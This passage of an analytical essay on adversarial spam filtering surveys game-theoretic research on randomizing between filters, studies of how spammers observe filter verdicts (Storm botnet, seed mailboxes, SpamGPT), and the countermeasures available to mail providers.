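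These are good results against ordinary spam, but neither test included a spammer who adjusted messages to get through. Such a spammer could still easily reach users who have labeled nothing. Their personal weights are untrained, so they all have the same filter apart from small errors from shared slots, and a message that passes for one of them will pass for nearly all. If these users make up 80% of the total, and a tested message passes for all of them but for only a tenth of the rest, a mailing of 10 million would still deliver 8.2 million messages.

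An operator who wants users' filters to differ more than their labels make them differ has to add variation artificially, for example with hidden numbers that depend on the recipient, as in Microsoft's patent.

### How much webmail filters differ between users

A 2020 experiment at North Carolina State University shows how far Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo adapted their spam filters to individual users. Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, mainly studied whether the filters treated US political parties differently, but they also tested what happened when users corrected the filter. They opened 102 new accounts, divided equally between the three services, subscribed them to mail from 236 candidates of both parties, and collected 318,108 emails between July and November.

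The researchers left 22 accounts on each service untouched. Each service sent a similar share of campaign mail to the spam folder across these accounts, regardless of the account holder's assigned age, gender or ethnically associated name. The filters therefore seem to have been nearly uniform for users who do nothing, as in the Yahoo design. But the comparison covers only overall percentages, so the same message could still have gone to spam in one account and to the inbox in another.

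On each service, the researchers used three more groups of four accounts. In one group they opened every message, in another they regularly moved everything in the inbox to the spam folder, and in the third they moved everything in the spam folder to the inbox. Opening messages had almost no effect on any service, but moving them had a large effect on Gmail.

| What the researchers did in Gmail | Left-wing campaign mail sent to spam | Right-wing campaign mail sent to spam |
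|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Moved inbox mail to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Moved spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.34% |

Gmail began putting more mail in the inbox after the first round of moving messages out of spam. Outlook had been sending 95.8% of left-wing and 75.4% of right-wing campaign mail to spam, and moving those messages to the inbox lowered the figures by only about 5 and 8 percentage points. Yahoo reacted when the testers moved mail into the spam folder, but barely when they moved it out. The 2009 papers by Yahoo's researchers report experiments rather than a working service, so these results don't show that their design had failed.

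Business filters may vary more between recipients. Proofpoint said its newer engine scored mail differently for each recipient, but it gave no figures for how often two recipients got different verdicts.

Gmail's response shows that a large service can give users noticeably different filters, at least when they correct it repeatedly. It doesn't show what Gmail learned from the corrections. The filter may have adjusted the weights of words, or only recorded that these users wanted mail from these campaigns. If Gmail learned only about senders, two users with very different histories could still have the same filter for spam from an unfamiliar address.

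## Whether randomness pays against mass mailing

An operator can keep two filters and choose one at random for each message, which varies the filter spammers face without waiting for users to train their own. A spammer who tunes a mailing to one filter then risks having the other block some of the copies. Among researchers who have analyzed this choice as a game, some conclude that the operator should always choose at random, and others that the operator should usually pick the better filter and stay with it. They disagree largely because they make different assumptions about how often spam tuned to one filter also gets past the other.

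### A game with no stable pair of choices

Suppose the operator has filters A and B, and the spammer has two versions of the pills advertisement, one padded with office words and one with gardening words. The table gives invented numbers for how many of 10 million copies would reach an inbox.

| Version sent | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Office words | 8 million | 1 million |
| Gardening words | 2 million | 5 million |

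If the operator always uses filter A, the spammer sends the office version and 8 million copies arrive. The operator then does better with filter B, which lets only 1 million through. The spammer responds with the gardening version, the operator goes back to filter A, and the spammer goes back to the office version. For every pair of fixed choices, one side would do better by changing.

Game theorists call a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium if neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. This game has no equilibrium in fixed choices, but it has one in mixed strategies, where each side chooses among its options with set probabilities. If the operator uses filter A with probability p, the office version delivers 8p + (1 − p) million copies on average, and the gardening version delivers 2p + 5(1 − p) million. The spammer will send whichever delivers more, so the operator should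 make them equal:

1 + 7p = 5 − 3p, which gives p = 0.4

Either version then delivers 3.8 million copies. By the same reasoning, the spammer should send the office version 30% of the time, so that the operator gains nothing by favoring either filter.

The best fixed choice, filter B, would let through 5 million copies, 1.2 million more than the random choice. At Graham's rate of at most 15 replies per million, randomness reduces the spammer's replies from at most 75 to at most 57. The spammer can predict this loss if the operator chooses a filter separately for each message, because the number of copies delivered will then rarely differ from 3.8 million by more than 5,000. A mass mailer can make up for the lower delivery rate by sending about a third more emails. Someone who sends a single fraudulent invoice to one company has to gamble on whether it gets through.

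The table also leaves out the spammer's option of putting the office words and the gardening words in the same message. If 6 million copies of that message arrived under either filter, the spammer would always send it, and choosing between the filters at random would be no better than always using filter B. So the operator gains from choosing at random only if messages that pass both filters are hard to find or make poor advertisements.

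### Copying a filter that keeps changing

Vorobeychik and Li studied the choice between two filters without specifying any messages. They described the filters by their error rates on ordinary mail, ε₁ and ε₂, and by Δ, the share of ordinary mail on which the two disagree. The operator uses filter 1 with probability p and filter 2 with probability 1 − p. Biggio, Fumera and Roli had earlier proposed adding noise to a filter's boundary, but almost everyone else who studied attacks on classifiers had assumed a fixed boundary.

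An attacker can copy a fixed filter almost perfectly, but if the operator chooses between two filters at random, some error remains however much data the attacker collects. The attacker's best course is to copy whichever filter the operator uses more often. The copy is wrong when the operator happens to use the other filter and the two disagree, so its error rate is

Δ · min(p, 1 − p)

If the two filters disagree on 8% of mail and the operator uses one of them 80% of the time, the copy is wrong on 1.6% of messages. Using each filter half the time raises this to 4%, the maximum.

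A more confused attacker isn't necessarily a less successful one, so Vorobeychik and Li also modeled what the attacker does with the copy. In a targeted attack, the attacker finds one message that the copied filter wrongly passes. The attack succeeds whenever the operator uses that filter. When the operator uses the other one, they assume that the attack still succeeds with probability 1 − Δ. An attack on filter 1 then succeeds with probability

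p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ) = 1 − Δ + pΔ

and an attack on filter 2 succeeds with probability 1 − pΔ. The attacker chooses the larger of the two, so the operator does best by making them equal, at p = 1/2. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2.

The operator should use both filters equally, no matter how much their error rates differ, because the attacker has already found a message that the copied filter gets wrong.

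### Why accurate filters gain least

Suppose the two filters have error rates of 5% and 3%. They can disagree about a message only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate Δ is at most 8%, and it reaches 8% only if they never make the same mistake. Under the best randomization, a targeted attack still succeeds at least 96% of the time. If the worse filter makes every mistake the better one makes, Δ is only 2% and the attack succeeds 99% of the time. In a mailing of 10 million, randomness would stop between 100,000 and 400,000 copies.

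Randomizing between the filters raises the error rate on ordinary mail from 3% with the better filter alone to 4% with both used equally. At best, it prevents four mistakes per hundred tuned messages and adds one per hundred ordinary messages. If the operator minds all mistakes equally, randomizing is worthwhile only when tuned messages make up more than a fifth of the mail.

Vorobeychik and Li derive a general rule of this kind. If the operator gives weight β to misleading the attacker and 1 − β to accuracy on ordinary mail, equal use is best when

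βΔ > (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂)

When the inequality goes the other way, the operator should use the better filter alone. With Δ at 8%, the change comes at β = 0.2. In this model, the best choice jumps from equal use to no randomness instead of shifting gradually as the better filter's advantage grows. This is because each small increase in p, up to one half, brings the same benefit and the same loss, so if the first increase is worthwhile, all of them are.

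The bound on Δ leads Vorobeychik and Li to conclude that better filters do worse after a targeted attack, a result they call "remarkable." Filters with error rates of 20% and 18% could disagree on as much as 38% of mail, which would lower the attacker's success rate to 81%. But such filters would make too many errors for anyone to want to use them. Vorobeychik and Li take the result as a sign that looking only at targeted attacks gives an incomplete picture, not as a reason to use bad filters.

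Their experiments on Enron email showed the same tendency. They divided the features into two non-overlapping groups, trained one filter on each, and chose between the filters with equal probability. With little training mail, the filters differed a lot and the attacker's copies were noticeably worse than copies of a fixed filter. With more training mail, the filters became more alike and most of the advantage disappeared, for both naive Bayes and support vector machines. A large mail provider has more training mail than a small one, so by this measure it would gain less from randomness. But the experiments measured how well an attacker could copy the filters, not how much spam got through.

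### When the attacker changes many messages at once

Vorobeychik and Li contrast targeted attacks with indiscriminate ones, in which the attacker alters a broad class of messages without picking out one that works. In their simplest model, the attack affects a share f of messages, and every affected message gets the wrong verdict. The filters make their usual mistakes on the rest, so the total error rate is

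f + (1 − f)(pε₁ + (1 − p)ε₂)

If f is 30%, the error rate is 32.1% with the better filter alone and 32.8% with both filters used equally. Randomness does not reduce errors on the affected messages, and it adds errors on the others.

The one exception in this model is when the better filter is easier to manipulate. The operator might then use the worse filter half the time so that attackers target that one. With these error rates, if attackers can manipulate the worse filter on 30% of messages, this tactic would help once they could manipulate the better one on more than about 30.7%. Vorobeychik and Li think the two figures would usually be about equal in practice. The tactic also works only if attackers target the filter they see most often. If they choose the most damaging attack, the operator should always use the better filter.

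A more complicated version lets the attacker treat messages differently depending on whether the filter currently gets them right. This strengthens the case for randomness, but using the better filter alone still does better under a wide range of conditions.

Vorobeychik and Li say that spam tends to be indiscriminate, while spear phishing, which sends a tailored message to a particular person, is more targeted. They give no data for this, and it fits some spam better than others. Padding every message with random dictionary words is an indiscriminate attack. But Cutwail's customers adjusted a template until it passed SpamAssassin and then mailed enormous numbers of copies. By Vorobeychik and Li's definition, that is a targeted attack regardless of the number of recipients, because the spammer chose the message to evade the filter.

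If both filters are accurate, classifying an attack as indiscriminate or targeted makes less difference than it seems to. The advice for an indiscriminate attack is usually not to randomize. For a targeted attack, it is to choose each filter with equal probability, which gains at most four percentage points in the example.

### Spam that beats both filters

Both results depend on how much of an attack on one filter carries over to the other. The simplest indiscriminate model assumes that either filter misclassifies any message the attack affects, so carryover is complete and randomness could hardly help. In the targeted model, carryover is 1 − Δ, which is at least 92% for the filters with error rates of 5% and 3%.

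That second figure is doubtful. Δ measures how often the filters classify ordinary mail differently, but a spammer tunes a message to exploit a weakness in one particular filter, and another filter may not share that weakness. Two filters could classify 98% of everyday messages the same way and still differ on most messages built to fool one of them. Vorobeychik and Li acknowledge that they use the ordinary distribution of mail here, and say it makes no difference to their analysis. It doesn't change their advice to use both filters equally, but it greatly affects how much the operator gains by following it.

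Let s be the share of messages tuned to one filter that also pass the other. If the operator uses each filter half the time, (1 + s)/2 of the tuned messages arrive.

| Carryover | s | Tuned messages that arrive | Deliveries from 10 million emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, as in the simplest indiscriminate model | 100% | 100% | 10 million |
| Targeted model with error rates of 5% and 3%, at best | 92% | 96% | 9.6 million |
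| Roughly the average in the network traffic experiment | 50% | 75% | 7.5 million |
| None | 0% | 50% | 5 million |

The third row comes from a test of language models that sort network traffic, in which evasions built on a simpler model worked against them about half the time. The result may be a poor guide to two spam filters trained on the same mail, but it shows that two useful classifiers can have rather different weaknesses.

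Colbaugh and Glass (2012), in *Proactive Defense for Evolving Cyber Threats*, reached a much more favorable conclusion about randomness. Their "moving target defense" randomly divides the features into several groups, trains one filter on each group, and switches between the filters at set times. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the operator should give every filter the same chance of being chosen at each switch, even if some are more accurate than others. Using the best filter more often would give attackers more opportunities to study it, and it would end up less effective than the rest.

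The proof assumes that every filter works reasonably well before attackers study it, and that attackers are good enough at reverse engineering to do serious damage to any of them. Colbaugh, Glass and Zage (2013) loosened these conditions in a later presentation, *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense*. Equal switching is best if either the attackers adapt well or the filters are equally good, and it remains nearly best as the conditions weaken.

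Hiding which filter is in use helps only if attackers need to know it. If one piece of spam could beat every filter, secrecy would achieve nothing, and the operator might as well use the most accurate filter. So Colbaugh and Glass differ from Vorobeychik and Li mainly over whether spam that beats one filter also beats the others, and less over whether the attack is targeted. Colbaugh and Glass's simulated spammer makes the same change to every spam message, which looks more like an indiscriminate attack than a targeted one.

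Colbaugh and Glass tested random switching between two naive Bayes spam filters against an attacker who calculated the most damaging change. It did substantially better than a well-tuned fixed filter. Switching with equal probability also did better than switching with unequal probabilities, especially against strong attacks. But they calculated the attack as a shift in the filter's features and didn't have to write an email that would produce it. Their attacker also tried to work out which filter was in use and beat that one, while a real spammer could look for wording that passes both.

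### When a better sales pitch is harder to hide

In the models so far, the attacker doesn't care how much of the sales pitch survives. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio built a game in which some attacks are worth more than others. The attacker chooses an attack worth R and loses a fixed amount c if the defender detects it. The defender can use any classifier but is penalized for false alarms.

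They found that in most cases the defender has to randomize. An attacker facing a fixed rule would choose the most valuable attack it misses, and the defender would then write a new rule to catch that attack. They also found that the defender only needs to pick a cut-off at random and flag everything worth at least that much to the attacker.

The defender chooses the probabilities so that the attacker is indifferent between stopping and making one more hit on a target. In one example, the attacker gains 1 from each additional hit and loses 120 if detected. Over the range where the defender randomizes, each successive cut-off therefore gets a probability of 1/120, so that one more hit raises the chance of detection by 1/120 and the expected loss cancels the gain. The attacker mostly copies the behavior of ordinary users, but only the part that brings the highest rewards.

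Dritsoula and colleagues mention spam as an application when they introduce their game, but later say the game doesn't cover sorting incoming email. Their model's attacker keeps the reward even after detection, as a publisher of fake news keeps the advertising money from stories people have already read, whereas a spammer earns nothing from a message the recipient never sees.

Their reasoning can still be adapted to spam. Suppose each delivered copy of the full pills advertisement is worth 4 to the spammer, a version without the link is worth 2, and a vague hint is worth 1. Suppose also that 1% of legitimate mail looks like the full advertisement and 2% looks like the version without the link, as messages from pharmacies might.

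| What the filter does | Spammer's best average return per email | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Always blocks the full advertisement only | 2 | 1% |
| Always blocks both stronger versions | 1 | 3% |
| Blocks the full advertisement 75% of the time and the version without a link 50% of the time | 1 | 1.75% |

Under the random rule, every version earns the spammer an average of 1 per email sent, the same as under the stricter fixed rule, but much less legitimate mail is blocked. A fixed filter has to block everything that resembles a strong pitch to get this result. A randomized filter can let some of that mail through, as long as it blocks it often enough to make the strong pitch no more profitable than the weak one.

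This is a better argument for randomness against mass mailing than the hope of confusing the spammer. It works even if the spammer knows all the probabilities, and it relies on average results being predictable in large mailings. But the numbers are invented, and the operator would have to know roughly what each version is worth to the spammer. The argument also assumes that spammers can't find a full advertisement that the filter mistakes for harmless mail, and they add good words to their messages to achieve exactly that.

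### A randomized game that produced a sturdier filter

Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, used randomness in training a filter. In earlier work by other researchers, the learning algorithm and a simulated attacker each settled on a fixed strategy. Rota Bulò and colleagues had the learner pick a probability distribution over the filter's weights and the attacker pick one over altered messages, then trained the filter by searching for an equilibrium between the two.

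Rota Bulò and colleagues compared four linear filters, all based on support vector machines, on a public collection of 75,419 emails from 2007. The filters used 1,000 words as features, were trained on 1,000 messages, and blocked 1% of legitimate mail. The attacker knew the filter perfectly and could add or remove a limited number of words, starting with those that had the largest weights.

| Filter | How it prepares for attacks | Result as the attacker changed more words |
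|---|---|---|
| Standard | No preparation | Baseline |
| NashSVM | Game with fixed strategies | No clear improvement |
| InvarSVM | Assumes the worst possible changes to a set number of features | More robust |
| Randomized game | Game with random strategies | More robust |

All four filters caught nearly the same amount of spam when nobody attacked them. Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the improvement to more even weights. If a filter gives "attached" a weight of −3, adding that one word can get the advertisement past it, but if the filter spreads the same weight over ten words, the spammer has to add all ten for the same effect.

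InvarSVM also produced more even weights, and it involves no random choice. The attacker in the test knew the weights of the filter under attack, so uncertainty about them can't explain the result either. The experiment is therefore good evidence for training a filter against simulated attacks, but it provides little evidence about whether the filter should give random verdicts. Rota Bulò and colleagues leave open how the added robustness relates to the use of probability distributions.

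### Proofs that mixtures can beat a single classifier

Later researchers, working mostly on images, again asked whether randomness helps a defender who can choose from a very large set of classifiers. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who can change each image slightly but incurs a small penalty for doing so. They proved that this game has no equilibrium in which both sides make fixed choices. The best attack moves images across the classifier's boundary, and the defender's best reply is to change the verdict where they land, which creates a new boundary to attack.

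They also proved that for any given classifier, some mixture does better. To build the mixture, the defender works out the best attack on the original classifier and trains a second one to withstand it. In a small illustration, 8 attacks succeed against the original classifier, and retraining it on those attacks lowers the number to 7. Choosing between the original and a second classifier with equal probability makes some new attacks possible, but many of the old ones work only half the time, so the average number of successful attacks falls to 6.5.

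On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the mixture classified 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for a single network trained to resist attacks. On unaltered images, the mixture scored 80% and the single network 83%.

In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues let the attacker randomize too. They proved that the game then always has at least an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its strategy.

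The experimental evidence has held up less well than the theory. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the usual way of testing such mixtures makes them look stronger than they are. Under an attack designed for mixtures, they were more vulnerable than single networks trained to resist attacks. The improvement from 42% to 55% is therefore not good evidence that randomness made the classifier safer.

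Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, then limited what the theory implies by showing that a mixture can beat every classifier in the set it draws from, but that for any randomized classifier with two possible verdicts, some fixed classifier outside that set does at least as well.

For example, an operator with two spam filters could pick one at random for each message, with equal probability. The operator could instead run both on every message and apply a fixed rule. A strict rule blocks a message if either filter flags it, while a lenient rule blocks it only if both do. If a spammer has tuned a message so that it passes one filter but fails the other, the random choice lets it through half the time, the strict rule never does, and the lenient rule always does. For any message, legitimate or not, the random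 choice's probability of blocking it is the average of the two fixed rules' probabilities. Therefore, however the operator weighs blocking legitimate mail against delivering spam, at least one of the fixed rules does at least as well as the random choice.

In the table with office and gardening words, the strict rule would let through at most 1 million copies of the office version and 2 million of the gardening version, compared with 3.8 million for the best mixture. It would also block more legitimate mail. If each filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate messages and the two never block the same one, the strict rule blocks 2%. The operator would have to decide whether stopping the extra spam is worth losing the extra legitimate mail.

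This argument holds when attackers care only about whether some permitted change gets the message through. It fails when they value some versions more than others, as in the example where a stronger pitch was worth more. A spammer can send the most valuable version that always passes a fixed filter, but must accept a lower delivery rate to send the full advertisement through the random one. Pinot and colleagues also needed a penalty on the attacker's changes, and point out that without one their game can have an equilibrium in fixed choices. So randomness is most likely to help against spammers who lose something each time they disguise the pitch. How much they lose is harder to say, because they lose very little by adding a few good words at the bottom of an email.

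### Measuring carryover in real spam

A mail provider could measure s without randomizing anything. It would keep filter A in service and train filter B on different features of the same mail, such as sending patterns and headers instead of words. The two filters should block equal shares of legitimate mail. The provider would then collect spam that got past A and was later reported by recipients, pick out the large mailings that spammers seem to have tested first, and run those messages through B without letting B affect delivery. The share that B passes is s. By comparing s with the share B passes from mailings that show no sign of testing, the provider could learn whether tuned spam gets past B less often than other spam that A misses.

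This would give the value of s before spammers knew about B. The provider would then have to use the random choice for some months to see whether s rose as spammers looked for versions that pass both filters, and whether those versions kept the full pitch. Over the same months, it would need to test the strict rule on comparable groups of customers, with both filters' thresholds raised until the rule blocked no more legitimate mail than the random choice did.

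If s were 90%, choosing at random could stop only 5% of tuned spam, and few operators would bother. If s were 20%, choosing at random would stop 40%, but blocking mail that either filter flags would stop 80% at the original thresholds. The case for randomness would then depend on how much of that advantage remained after operators raised the thresholds to protect legitimate mail.

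## Whether spammers can see the filter's verdicts

In the models of randomized filters, the attacker always learns how the filter classified each test message. A real spammer works outside the mail service and has to infer the verdict from whatever comes back.

| Channel | What the spammer can observe | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Seed mailbox | Which folder one copy reached | Whether other people's copies went to the same folder |
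| Refusal or error code | Whether the recipient's mail server accepted the message | Which folder an accepted message reached |
| Remote image | That someone opened the message | Why the image didn't load for everyone else |
| Clicks and sales | That someone followed the link or tried to buy | Whether the others never saw the message or didn't want the product |

### How spammers got into AOL

The best-known case of spammers beating a hidden filter was discovered by accident. Some filters of the early 2000s shared hashes, short fingerprints calculated from a message's content. When users reported a message as spam, its fingerprint went into a shared database so that every other site could block identical copies. According to Apache SpamAssassin, spammers responded in 2002 and 2003 by developing "hashbusters", random text that gives each copy a different fingerprint.

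SpamAssassin's developers assumed that spammers were targeting Razor, DCC and Pyzor, the open-source databases that SpamAssassin consulted. Then Mason found the documentation for Send-Safe, a program for sending spam, and in 2004 he posted part of its FAQ on his blog, jmason.ie. The FAQ recommended a way of encoding messages to anyone who wanted to "get into AOL", and explained that the encoding made every copy different, which interfered with filters that look for many copies of one message. AOL had a similar system, which it had never published. The documentation didn't mention the open-source databases.

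How the spammers learned what AOL was doing is less certain. SpamAssassin attributes this to trial and error, "possibly" with test accounts at AOL and changes made by hand. The documentation shows what Send-Safe's makers wanted to evade, but not how they discovered it. They could have guessed, since Razor had already made the idea public, and then checked with an AOL account.

The spammers also needed to know only that AOL compared copies, whereas finding good words for a filter with thousands of hidden weights takes thousands of tests. Adding a random number to each score wouldn't have protected AOL much, because the altered copies no longer matched anything in its database.

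### Test accounts and error codes in the Storm botnet

Researchers who infiltrated Storm, a large botnet, recorded what may have been a test in progress. In *On the Spam Campaign Trail*, Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues report that they ran 16 infected machines in a controlled setting from December 2007 to February 2008 and recorded the instructions that passed through them. One set of instructions sent spam to just four addresses, all at large email providers. A few hours later, a modified version of the message went to the same addresses. The researchers speculate that Storm's operator was checking new spam against the providers' filters. They also recorded about 22,000 different message templates, far more than the number of campaigns, which suggests that the messages were constantly being adjusted.

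Computers in the Storm botnet reported the result of each delivery attempt to their controllers. Only a sixth of the attempts succeeded, and Kreibich and colleagues worked out the stage at which the others failed. The stage matters because a mail server receives the text of a message last, so it cannot have based an earlier rejection on the text.

| Result | Share of attempts | What the server had received |
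|---|---|---|
| Infected computer couldn't find or reach the server | 18% | At most, the computer's network address |
| Server didn't give the usual greeting | 28% | The computer's network address |
| Failure while exchanging names and addresses | 33% | Some or all of the names and addresses, but no text |
| Failure while sending the message itself | 4% | Possibly the text |
| Server accepted the message | 17% | The whole message |

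At most 4% of delivery attempts ended in an error that could have depended on the message's wording. Stone-Gross and colleagues found similarly few content warnings in Cutwail's records. Spammers can use error codes to remove dead addresses from a mailing list and to learn that a sending computer has a bad reputation, but they can learn little from them about good words.

Acceptance also doesn't show a spammer whether the filter marked a message as spam. Mailbox providers report whether they accepted a message but not which folder it reached, according to *Inbox Placement*, a help page from Mailgun, a company that sends email for businesses.

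*Spamalytics* (2008), a second study of Storm by Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, added the researchers' test accounts to the botnet's mailing lists. Hotmail refused most of the spam during delivery. Gmail accepted a significant fraction and then filed it as junk, so a spammer who relied on error codes could have wrongly concluded that this mail had reached the inbox. Of every million pharmacy advertisements sent to the test accounts, about 68 reached the inbox at Gmail, 17 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' department, on a slightly lenient setting, let through about 1,310 per million. Kanich and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these numbers because they come from one campaign over a short period.

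If Storm's operators were still checking their four mailboxes that spring, they must have seen nearly everything go to spam, and they sent the campaign anyway. Evidently they couldn't change a verdict just because they could see it. They may also have had good reason to ignore it. Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail accounted for only about 16.5% of the addresses on Storm's lists, and the campaign drew about 30 visits to the pharmacy's website per million messages sent. If every provider had filtered as well as Yahoo, fewer messages would have reached inboxes than there were visitors to the site. Most visitors must have used providers with weaker filters or looked in their spam folders, and a few seed mailboxes at the largest services would have revealed neither.

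### Openings, clicks and sales

A spammer can also learn from recipients directly, as Graham-Cumming did with remote images in the attack on POPFile. But an image may fail to load because the filter blocked the message, because the recipient ignored it, or because the email program doesn't load images from strangers. The last reason became much more common in 2004, when Microsoft changed Outlook Express to block such images by default unless the sender was in the user's address book. Coding Horror welcomed the change, arguing that even a tiny amount of feedback could help spammers defeat any filter.

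Clicks are harder for an email program to suppress, and they come from the people the spammer wants to reach. Kanich and colleagues measured clicks by replacing the links in Storm's spam with links to harmless copies of the advertised sites.

| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 |
| Messages accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site, without automated visitors | 10,522 |
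| Attempts to buy | 28 |

Storm's pharmacy got one attempted purchase for every 12 million messages sent, far too few to compare two versions of an advertisement. Graham's figure of at most 15 replies per million messages was much higher.

Visits are more common, but a spammer would still need a large mailing to learn much from them. A million copies of one version would bring about 30 visits. If a million copies of another version brought 25, the difference could easily be chance. Even a clear difference wouldn't show whether the second version had reached fewer inboxes or attracted fewer readers.

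Many of the clicks came from programs that security researchers and anti-spam systems run to visit the links in spam automatically. These programs came from only about 10% of the network addresses that visited the pharmacy, but they used 55% of the tracking codes that came back. Almost 30% of their visits came within 20 seconds of the spam going out. A spammer who didn't know how to filter out these visits would greatly overestimate how many messages were reaching readers.

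### Inbox-placement testing

Legitimate businesses can't see which folder their newsletters reach either, so they openly pay for the kind of test that Storm's operator seems to have run. A testing company keeps seed mailboxes at many providers, the customer sends a campaign to them, and the company reports where each copy went. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells this test as part of its email service. According to AWS's *Inbox placement tests*, customers usually learn within two to four hours what percentage of their mail reached the inbox, went to spam or went missing at each provider.

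The companies disagree about how far customers should trust seed test results. Validity's *The Do's and Don'ts of Seed Testing* says that if messages go to spam in the seed mailboxes, there is a high chance that they are going to subscribers' spam folders too. Twilio's *How to use email seed list testing effectively* warns that a test can cause needless alarm or false confidence, because providers now rely heavily on whether people open, read and move a sender's mail, and seed mailboxes have no such history. Suped's *How valuable are seed lists for email marketing* (2025), updated in October 2026, recommends seed lists only as a "directional diagnostic". Neither Validity nor Twilio says how often a seed mailbox and a subscriber's mailbox agree. A provider such as Google could measure this exactly, because it has a record of where every copy went.

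The best defense of testing with seed mailboxes comes from Spam Resource (2022), a blog whose author manages a testing product. It concedes that Gmail tailors its filter to each user and that seed mailboxes miss this. But it argues that most subscribers rarely click on anything, so Gmail has little feedback from them and falls back on the sender's general reputation. For those subscribers, a seed mailbox shows the same default verdict.

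This argument is even stronger for spammers than for the marketers it was meant to reassure. A shop's regular customers may have opened its mail for years, and a seed mailbox can't imitate that history. A spammer's recipients usually have no history with the sender, just like a seed mailbox. The missing history that worries Twilio therefore matters less for spammers, although recipients' filters may still have learned different words from the seed mailbox's filter.

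The age of a mailbox matters to spammers. GlockApps' *Why do I get different results for your seed emails*, updated in October 2025, warns that new accounts put mail in the inbox almost by default because their filters have had nothing to learn from. The company therefore keeps one set of Gmail accounts that are at least six months old and another that are at least four years old. GlockApps' *Understanding the Difference Between Gmail Email Addresses on the Seed List* says that the younger accounts may put mail in the inbox while the older ones send most or all of the same mail to spam, apparently because they have received so much mail that nobody read. GlockApps bases this on thousands of its own tests but publishes no counts. If GlockApps is right, a spammer who tests with a new account will overestimate how much mail reaches the inbox, while one who keeps the same unread account for years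 may underestimate it.

### A public test that others couldn't repeat

A political dispute in 2025 showed how hard it can be to interpret a few test messages. Targeted Victory, a Republican marketing firm, made a video of two nearly identical emails in Gmail. One linked to a document that led to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, and the other to a document that led to ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. Gmail put a warning on the WinRed email only. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, then relied on press reports of the firm's findings when he wrote to Google's parent company about possible partisan filtering.

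Two newsrooms repeated the test but did not reproduce its result. Reason's *Donald Trump's Antitrust Enforcers Continue Their Harassment Campaign Against Google* (2025) reports that neither email triggered a warning when the magazine recreated the video or linked directly to the two platforms. *The Tennessean* saw no warnings either. A Google spokesperson told the newspaper that Gmail applies its filters equally to everyone, and that an outside company had put WinRed on a blocklist after campaigns mailed people who hadn't signed up.

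Companies that run spam traps gave Krebs on Security (2025) a similar explanation. WinRed's mail reached their traps far more often than ActBlue's, and the head of the blocklist SURBL said the problem was how the mail was sent, regardless of its content.

The failed repetitions don't prove that the original warning was a fluke, because the blocklist might have changed in the meantime and the newsrooms used different accounts. Spammers also have trouble telling what caused a verdict. A spammer who replaces words after a message goes to spam will waste the effort if the real cause is a link or the sender's reputation, and may credit the last edit if a later message gets through because a blocklist entry expired.

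### When the mailing differs from the test

Suppose a filter adds a hidden number to each score, fixed for each recipient and equally likely to fall anywhere between −1.0 and +1.0. The version of the pills advertisement with only "meeting" added scores 5.3. In a seed mailbox whose number is −0.5, it scores 4.8 and passes, so the spammer stops editing and starts the mailing. But the advertisement passes only for the 35% of recipients whose number is below −0.3. Testing on more mailboxes would show the spammer that verdicts differ between recipients.

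The sender's reputation can also change once the mailing begins. The test run that Kreibich and colleagues noticed went to four addresses, while each of Storm's computers sent an average of 152 messages a minute. Spam traps and users' reports can put such a computer on a blocklist within hours, as happened to most of Cutwail's computers, so a message that passed at first could be blocked later that day even if neither its text nor the filter had changed.

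Spammers add some uncertainty themselves. Storm's templates filled in names, subject lines and links at random to make copies hard to match. The copy in the seed mailbox was therefore one of many variants, and some might have scored worse.

Criminals still want to test their mail. Varonis' *SpamGPT* (2025) describes a $5,000 toolkit, advertised on underground forums, that automatically sends trial messages and checks whether they reached the inbox. A screenshot shows it set up with 20 sending servers and 4 monitoring mailboxes, the same number of mailboxes that Storm's operator used in 2008. Its sellers guarantee delivery to the inbox at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. IRONSCALES's *SpamGPT* calls such claims unverified and notes that no security team had publicly linked a real campaign to the toolkit. The advertisement is good evidence that spammers want to see verdicts, but it does little to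 show that seeing them gets much spam delivered.

### Weakening or falsifying the feedback

A mail service could make accounts more expensive to open, but this would mainly stop systematic searches for good words. Suppose an account costs $10 and the service closes it after 30 suspicious test messages. Lowd and Meek's First-N attack needed about 3,083 queries against naive Bayes, which would take 103 accounts and cost $1,030. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate that spammers could buy delivery for less than $80 per million messages, so the accounts would cost more than sending 10 million messages. But a spammer who only checks a finished message in four mailboxes would pay $40.

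The service could also try to recognize the test accounts. Kreibich and colleagues suggested, but did not test, looking for a message that goes to a handful of addresses and gets flagged as spam, followed by a similar message sent to many people. A provider that spotted this pattern might detect a campaign as it began, and might even identify the spammer from logins to the test account. PlusVibe, which sells placement tests, says that spam filters can easily recognize seed mailboxes on obvious testing domains, which may distort the results. It therefore uses domains that look like those of ordinary users, as a careful spammer would.

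Once a provider had identified a test account, it could lie to the spammer by putting every trial message in that account's inbox. The spammer would then send millions of copies of a message that the filter blocks everywhere else. But legitimate companies test their newsletters in much the same way, and false results would mislead them too. If the provider misidentified an account, a real person would get the spam. The spammer might also notice that a message with perfect test results brought no clicks.

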